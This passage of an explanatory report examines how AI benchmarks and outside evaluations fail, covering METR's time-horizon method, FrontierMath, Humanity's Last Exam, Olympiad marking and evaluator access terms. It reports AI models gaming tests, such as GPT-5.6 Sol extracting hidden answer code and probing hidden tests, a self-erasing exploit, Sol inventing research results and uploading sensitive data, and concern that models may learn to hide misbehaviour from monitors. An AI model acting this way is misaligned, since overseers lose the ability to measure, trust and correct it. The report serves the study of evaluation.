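Other models have cheated without anyone asking them to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of test runs. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see how the scorer worked. Anthropic documented a case in which its Mythos Preview model, unable to solve a task directly, used an exploit that then erased itself. Real agents, then, do sometimes behave like BenchJack. Nobody has shown cheating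 behind most published scores, but a reader who sees only the number can't rule it out.

Faulty benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 168 benchmarks for problems such as missing instructions and overly rigid scorers. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on the second version of Terminal-Bench. OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

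The same benchmark can therefore give a cheating agent full marks and score an honest one too low. Undeserved full marks are more embarrassing in a contest, but scores that are too low are worse in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a task that no model can pass for technical reasons looks like evidence of safety. It is reasonable to delete such tasks if experts have identified the fault in the task itself, as they did to check this audit. Deleting tasks simply because of how models scored on them would repeat the mistake in the WinoGrande filter.

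### Why one round of repairs isn't enough

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the repaired benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

Repairs worked best where the original design separated the agent well from the scorer. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair cut the exploitable share from near 100% to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no more exploits on those two, but a different attacker might, especially since the same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs.

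Wang and colleagues recommend that designers look for such faults before they release a benchmark, and offer a checklist of 30 questions. They argue that monitoring during a test is too unreliable to be the only protection. The advice is sensible, but a tester who both repairs tasks and reviews runs can still end up without a usable score, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

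METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts). Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
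2. It connects the model to suitable tools and adjusts the set-up on a small, separate group of tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main suite six times.
3. Staff and automated checks flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them and settle the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve can be written as

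$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and $\beta$ is 1. It should complete about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of half an hour or less.

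A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

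The estimate becomes less reliable for strong models because it depends on tasks that they fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. Even the larger suite had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

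The human times are also open to question. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that averaging only the successful attempts ignores everyone who gave up or got it wrong. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

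Equal ratios of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, human time tracks difficulty for AI fairly well, so the measure has reasonable construct validity for the longer software tasks that matter here.

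### Three results from the same runs

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to its raw reasoning. METR counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

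METR then calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Horizons had been doubling roughly every 89 days since 2024, so that gap equals about thirteen months of progress. By comparison, if the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, the lowest estimate would move only to about 5 or 26 hours.

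An invented example shows how the three rules can give different time horizons for the same runs. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks, honestly solves six, honestly fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% horizon is below ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above ten hours. If the tester leaves those runs out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about ten hours.

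In the example, the second rule can't determine how far above ten hours the horizon lies unless the model fails some longer tasks. A lack of such failures probably also explains Sol's result of 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR's tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. When cheating runs count as successes, too few failures remain to show where the curve falls to one half, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond the longest task. The figure therefore isn't evidence that Sol could do almost seven weeks of full-time work. The interval for the middle estimate extends up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of such work, which mainly reflects how little information remained.

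METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

### What a cheating run is evidence of

METR's usual rule is natural if the question is whether a model has the skill being tested. Finding the expected answer in a hidden file doesn't show that an agent could have worked it out. But a model may take the shortcut because it is quicker, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model. That penalty is fair in a contest, but in a threshold test it lets a model lower its measured ability by breaking the rules, and the developer benefits from the lower result.

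Counting cheating as success avoids that problem. Another argument for it is that an agent that finds a way round a test's limits has shown a skill, and that skill may be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach in July showed. But it isn't always the skill named in the criterion. In real AI research there is no hidden file with the answer, because nobody knows the answer yet, so a model that could only find such files would contribute little. In a cyberattack, however, finding hidden information and getting past restrictions is much of the job. The same run could reasonably count as a failure in a test of AI research and a success in a test of cyberattack.

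Scientists often leave out spoiled trials, and leaving out runs where the model cheated requires no assumption about what it could have done otherwise. This works if cheating is unrelated to how hard the task is. Leaving out Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. If Sol also tended to cheat when it was stuck, the remaining runs would make it look better than it was.

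All three rules depend on someone noticing the cheating. A cheating run that the reviewers miss counts as a legitimate success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to hide it.

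Sol also cheated outside tests. According to OpenAI figures reported by Transformer, in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work, Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. The rate was low but higher than the previous model's.

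A tester can also fix the tasks and run them again. METR had changed or removed some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on, and it thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. But a time horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, and the Berkeley results suggest that after one round of repairs the model may just find another loophole. A tester working just before a release may not have time for several rounds.

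### Why METR still placed Sol below the Critical level

Although it had no reliable time horizon, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.)

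The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. Undetected cheating normally raises a score, so if Sol's scores were unremarkable even with cheating, they are stronger evidence that it wasn't far ahead. The scores would be misleading if the tasks were broken or OpenAI had put too little effort into eliciting Sol's capabilities.

According to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the trend is also better evidence than a single time horizon. But the trend can't show that a particular model is on it, and a sudden jump is the most important thing for a threshold test to detect. Recent points on the trend also come from a suite with few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models.

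Being close to the best existing models would put Sol below the Critical level only if those models were below that level too. They probably were in June 2026, because OpenAI's criterion requires a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, while METR's tasks are tidier than real research and agents do worse on messier work. But the argument gets weaker each time evaluators use it. If they clear each model because it is only slightly better than the last, a series of small improvements could cross the threshold without any single evaluation detecting it.

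Earlier that month, METR had also relied on this kind of evidence for a reason other than cheating. It couldn't establish an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend and on information from the developer. It had also observed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success.

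Those observations may be more useful than another estimate of the time horizon, because they concern what a model would need to run a research project by itself. But they are harder to turn into a number that could trigger a rule.

### METR's new tasks

By November, METR had added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in its original suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The longer tasks give the suite some room to measure stronger models again, though continued exponential growth would use it up.

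Newsroom America describes two of the tasks that require judgement, where a program can't check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

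These results suggest that a long time horizon on checkable tasks overstates how close a model is to replacing a researcher. OpenAI reported a similar gap between its models' results on METR's original tasks and on real work that its employees had assigned. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. Models may lack an ability that research needs, or they may have had less training on such work because developers can't easily reward a model for choosing a good research question. If the cause is training, the gap could narrow quickly once developers find a way to reward good choices.

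Human marking removes the automatic scorer that agents had learned to exploit, but it has the same problems as the Loebner Prize. The result depends on who the judges are and what they count as useful, and a model might learn to write proposals that impress them without being any good. Judges also take much longer than a scoring program, so there will be fewer results. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

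METR has also studied how AI affects a company's actual research. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought that full automation of AI research was unlikely, though it was uncertain. For that evaluation, it had access to the model through an interface, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR saw far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of that information from the published version. Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

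A doubling would be well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's criterion, although that criterion doesn't apply to Anthropic and the two measures have different baselines. An agent can't raise such a figure by tampering with a scorer, but the figure is still uncertain because METR and Anthropic's researchers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A developer would repeat the benchmarks' mistake if it tested a model's hacking ability in an environment where the model could access the program that scores it. If the developer hadn't set a rule in its framework for scoring cheating runs before the test, it could look at all three results and then choose the rule that put the model below the threshold.

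## Who holds the questions and who marks the answers

An AI agent that can open the scoring program's files can cheat without help. A company can gain a similar advantage without hacking if it owns the test questions or chooses who marks the answers. Two mathematics tests and a science exam had these problems in 2025, and AI developers face them whenever they let outsiders assess how dangerous a model is.

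### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A specialist needs hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest. Each answer is a number or some other object that a program can check, so nobody has to read a proof. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark, which surprised many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it.

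Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement a month later. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all of them except a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement, but it didn't get an answer until shortly before the o3 announcement.

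Meyer (2025) covered the backlash in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted his team should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Replying to critics in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that AI companies benefit greatly from having test sets their models haven't seen. That's true of a company's internal research, but it's less reassuring about a score the company plans to announce.

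OpenAI staff said they hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development, and no good evidence emerged that they had. But a company can benefit from problems it never trains on. Its researchers can see which branches of mathematics to train the model on, and they can test several versions of a model and announce the one that does best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

Epoch AI planned to settle such doubts with the remaining 50 problems, a holdout set for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems, the likely explanation would be contamination, meaning that the answers had got into its training data. However, *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the holdout set didn't exist yet when Epoch AI first mentioned it as a safeguard, so it couldn't have supported the December score.

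Fifty problems is also a small sample. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone would still separate the two scores by more than 13 percentage points about one time in twenty. A comparison like this could show that a company's model had memorised the solutions wholesale, but it would probably miss a modest advantage.

Epoch AI was stricter with Tier 4, a later set of even harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, and Epoch AI keeps both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Withholding both is better because a company that has only the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them. But this doesn't fully protect the questions, because unless a company hands over the model itself, the tester has to send them to the company's servers to run the test.

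### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. When Epoch AI tested it, the model solved about 10% of the problems.

There were several ordinary possible explanations for the 15-point gap, though it seemed to confirm the critics' suspicions. OpenAI had said in December that it got its score using a lot of computing time. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have given the model better tools, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used. The released o3 was also a different model from the one tested in December. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December chart had included a second, lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's.

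Memorisation is a rather poor explanation for the gap. A model that had memorised the solutions wouldn't have needed much computing time to repeat them, and it would also have done well in Epoch AI's test.

The 10% score was more useful to customers because it described the product on sale, but the 25% score would have been more useful for a safety decision because it was closer to what the model could do when somebody was willing to spend heavily on it. Outside testing protects against a developer's bias but does not by itself prevent weak elicitation, because an independent tester may have a smaller budget, worse tools and less familiarity with the model, all of which lower the score.

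### Errors that outsiders couldn't find

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, and had people check them before it published new scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

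FrontierMath was about nineteen months old by then. Companies and researchers had been quoting its scores, and nobody without access to the problems could have known how many were faulty. Epoch AI has published twelve problems as samples. If it had drawn twelve at random from the first version, about five would have been faulty, and mathematicians reading them would probably have reported the errors much earlier. Samples that a benchmark's makers pick as good examples can't show how common faults are, because the makers have likely checked those problems most carefully.

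The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). As with ImageNet, a stable ranking was good enough for a contest but not for a fixed pass mark.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026 with 88%, or about 36 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The best score on the uncorrected version in autumn 2025 was 13%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice, and the model solved six problems each time, though not the same six. Counting every problem it solved in either run would have raised its score to 17%.

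The top of FrontierMath is therefore close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates strong models. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI has set different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it sells the programs that check solutions and commits to giving every buyer the same access. A buyer can check whether a proposed solution works, but there is no stored solution to see.

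### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI took the opposite approach with Humanity's Last Exam and published most of its questions. They collected 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a contributor first submitted a question to several leading AI models. If the models got it right, the makers rejected it. If the models failed, the question went to human reviewers, who didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

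FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, noticed problems when it tried its agents on the exam. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. One of its agents compared the official answers with published research, and human experts reviewed a sample. FutureHouse concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* partly blames the short reviews.

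One trick question asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse reasonably objected that oganesson is probably not a gas, and that scientists don't count it when they measure the Earth's noble gases.

The rule that models had to fail may have done as much damage as the five-minute limit. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so the question gets through. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. Suppose only 4% of the 70,000 had wrong official answers. The models would have been marked as failing nearly all of those 2,800, which would have made up more than a fifth of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The filter meant to select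 hard questions also selected questions with wrong answers, and it would have done so more strongly as the models improved.

HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded in a revised version of their paper, where they reported that their own expert reviewers had disagreed with about 15% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in the subjects FutureHouse had examined. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report errors, and they keep a private set of questions to check whether models have merely learned the public ones.

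Both figures are rough counts of wrong answers, since experts who disagree with an answer may be mistaken. FutureHouse relied partly on an AI agent to find contradictions, and the makers were defending their own exam. But even 15% is a lot for a test whose scores appear in nearly every model announcement.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses it in version 5 of its overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the firm's October 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. On the original exam, the leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page puts Claude Fable 5 first on that exam with 55.5%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for the newer Fable 5.2 with tools.

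### How wrong answers distort a pass mark

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the official answers to 20 of them are wrong. A solver that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on those 20 and scores 80. It could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

More generally, if a model can solve a share $a$ of the questions and a share $e$ of the official answers is wrong, its score will be about

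$$s = a(1 - e)$$

A developer that has set a pass mark of 70% is then really asking for an ability of $0.70/(1-e)$, and the gap grows quickly.

| Wrong official answers | Score of a perfect solver | True ability needed to score 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 88% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | out of reach |

If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that can solve 85% of the problems scores 68% and stays below the threshold. In a contest, this would hurt all the strong entrants about equally, but in a test for dangerous capability it would mean missing a danger. The points lost are proportional to the model's ability, so the error would be worse in the range where the decision is hardest.

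By the same formula, if 15% of the public answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% would mean that it had solved about 87% of the questions with correct answers. A score well above 85% would be reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers, since that is the easiest way to match the wrong ones.

That last point is an advantage of a flawed public test, but nobody should plan on it. Outsiders can find errors in a public test, but models can also learn its answers. FutureHouse took about six months to publish a serious criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a third of the time it took for FrontierMath's errors to come out. Evaluators are moving towards secrecy because they are concerned about contamination. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to held-out questions in a September update "to prevent gaming". A secret test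 needs independent checks, which are only starting to become routine. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists a new benchmark auditing initiative among Epoch AI's projects.

### Two gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, keeps its problems secret until the day, so contamination is much less of a worry. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each, and officials called coordinators mark the proofs using an unpublished guide. In July 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points.

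On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points. The company had asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark each proof independently and then agree on a score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, but the contest's own coordinators had marked that model's proofs. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

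Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guide. He worked for a competitor, but the scoring supports his objection. OpenAI's model got nothing on the sixth problem, so it needed seven out of seven on each of the other five to win gold. If a coordinator had taken off one point because a proof skipped a case, it would have won silver. Markers chosen by a company can be slightly more forgiving about a skipped case without being dishonest, and that would have been enough to turn a silver into a gold.

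OpenAI published the proofs, which weakens the objection considerably because any mathematician could read them and look for gaps. Publishing a bare percentage from a private test helps much less, since it gives readers nothing to check.

Official marking can also leave out how the answers were produced. Google noted that the coordinators had confirmed its answers but had not examined the system or process behind them. The mathematician Terence Tao gave the example at the time of a team leader who gives students several days for each problem, lets them work together and submits only the best attempt. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then reach gold, and a coordinator who saw only the final proofs couldn't tell. Tao said he wouldn't comment on companies' self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the contest.

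The companies also argued about timing. People close to the contest reported that the organisers had asked AI companies to hold back their results until a week after the closing ceremony, so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI, which marked its own work, published its result first. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the organisers' request. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. The two companies may have heard different things because OpenAI hadn't joined the official marking.

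AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Once systems get full marks, the contest can't show which of them is better or how much harder a problem they could solve.

### Secret until the test, public afterwards

Newer mathematics tests address several of these complaints. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose setters know the solutions but have not yet made them public. First Proof (2026) describes the project's third round, in which five systems each had 24 hours, between 2 and 5 October, to work on ten problems with no human input. Thirty experts then met for two days and graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, much as CASP's assessors do. Wrong answers lost points, so guessing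 had no advantage. On 14 October First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs.

The best entrant, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven for $36 when tested directly. This is another example of how much a result can depend on what the tester spends.

First Proof gets most of the benefits of both approaches because it kept its problems secret for as long as necessary, then published the solutions and the referees' reasons, so a mathematician who doubts a grade can now check them. The drawback is that nobody can use those ten problems again, so the next round, in January 2027, needs a new set and thirty experts willing to mark it.

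Another approach is to do without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four systems resolved none.

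Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to fix faults that Tao had found in companies' announcements of mathematical discoveries. Companies publicise successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They also often leave out how much they spent and how much people helped. A fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and a published set-up correct these faults. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that contamination is still possible, since part of a solution may already be in the literature. But an open problem has no answer key to leak, and marking depends very little on the marker's opinion.

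Tests of dangerous capabilities can't copy all of this. Publishing questions about biological weapons and their answers after the test would be worse than any error it might expose. Outside scrutiny therefore has to come from the few people the developer allows to see the material, which makes the terms of their access very important.

### Evaluators as guests

OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, and there's no particular reason to doubt that. But an evaluator who knows the company can refuse approval may soften a sentence before anyone asks. Readers can't see this influence, and the evaluator may not notice it.

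Both leading American developers announced new terms that autumn. Anthropic's came on 15 October and OpenAI's in mid-November.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | METR, for one model | approves the text |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | six METR staff, with access similar to an employee's | no veto; can require narrow redactions |
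| OpenAI, November 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | can redact confidential information and request delays |

Letting a developer redact an evaluator's report is better than letting it approve the report. If the developer can only remove particular facts, the evaluator's conclusion stays in, and readers can learn that something is missing. How much is missing depends on what counts as narrow or confidential. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed left readers mostly unable to check the basis for the conclusion.

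Delaying an evaluator's finding can matter more than redacting it, because developers make threshold decisions around the time of a release. A finding that a model is over the threshold is far more useful the week before release than two months after it. OpenAI's terms allow it only to request a delay, so an assessor could presumably refuse, though one that hopes to be invited back might find that awkward.

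A developer that helps decide which models and dangers an assessor examines has some of the power OpenAI had as the owner of FrontierMath's problems. It can influence which questions the assessor asks, though it can't change the answers. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems broader in scope, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is half right, because METR's staff, like bank examiners, can see how the organisation works from day to day and don't have to rely on prepared documents. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. METR therefore has much less power than an examiner. To make up for this, it has to rely on reaching a much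 larger audience, since it can publish, while regulators generally keep bank examiners' reports confidential.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Five days after Anthropic announced those terms, METR published a review that shows the value of good access. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk.

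METR disagreed with Anthropic about why the risk was low. It thought the main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

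A marker with an answer key would have given Anthropic full marks, since the answer was "low" and METR agreed, but an Olympiad coordinator would have read the working and taken points off. The working matters because it affects how long the answer will hold. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it might stay low as models improve, but if weak capabilities keep it low, the argument fails once models become capable enough. METR's doubts about the detection methods mean that Anthropic might not notice when that happens.

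METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that led it to believe Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, since a description of gaps in monitoring could help a model or a person exploit those gaps. But readers learned that the public evidence gave too favourable a view only because METR was able to tell them. The review would have been much less valuable if an agreement had let the developer redact that statement along with the examples.

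It's to Anthropic's credit that such a critical review came out at all, a month before the company sold shares to the public. But a single case doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release.

### Audits that a company can't decline

Illinois is the first American state to make independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers, and it will require them every year from 2028. The main weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that the company can withdraw the invitation, and a developer won't be able to avoid the Illinois audit that way.

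However, a yearly audit is badly suited to judging individual models. At their recent rate of doubling, time horizons would grow about seventeenfold between audits, and a developer might release many models in the meantime. An auditor can more usefully check whether the developer followed its own procedures, which few outsiders can do today. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, kept all the results, and told its decision-makers about the bad ones.

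Auditors will also need technical knowledge found mostly inside the companies they audit and in a few small groups such as METR. If METR's staff spend years working alongside a developer's researchers, they will understand its models better than any newcomer could, but they may also find it harder to write that a colleague's safety case is poor. Financial auditors have long had the same problem. Some countries make companies change auditors after a set number of years, which would be difficult for AI with only a handful of qualified groups.

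If a developer wrote its own biological weapons questions, kept the answers secret and picked the markers, wrong answers in the key could hold its models' scores below the threshold for years. The errors could last that long because outsiders would be unable to check the key and the developer's staff would have little reason to.

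## OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, 2026

Even an assessor with full access to a model has to know what counts as reaching the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework's wording on cyberattack meant when they had to apply it to real models.

### The two conditions

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI gave two conditions for the Critical level, and a model has to meet only one. The first is that a model with suitable tools can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. It must be able to build exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and do so "without human intervention". The second is that the model, given only a general goal, can plan a "novel" kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish.

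"All severity levels" is the oddest of these phrases. Security teams commonly grade flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. The phrase may only mean that the worst flaws must be included, since a model that can exploit those can presumably exploit lesser ones. It could also mean that the model must succeed against every kind of flaw. The framework describes the danger as exploits "for all software", which points to the stricter reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high", and the stricter reading supports that description.

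The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many". Judges could disagree about whether a browser, a phone and a database are enough, and a judge who thinks of critical systems as power grids and banks might not count them at all. "Hardened" means that someone has strengthened a system's defences, which is a matter of degree. The High level, which is below Critical, refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so "hardened" alone presumably means better defended, but the framework doesn't specify how much better.

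Any test needs some human involvement, because somebody has to set the goal, supply the software and stop the model if it becomes dangerous. A judge therefore has to decide which kinds of involvement count as "human intervention".

The framework comes closest to explaining the term "novel", as its examples of novel operations include those that use "novel zero-days". If one previously unknown flaw is enough to make an attack novel, the second condition is much easier to meet than the first, because it sets no requirement for severity or for "many" systems.

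### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

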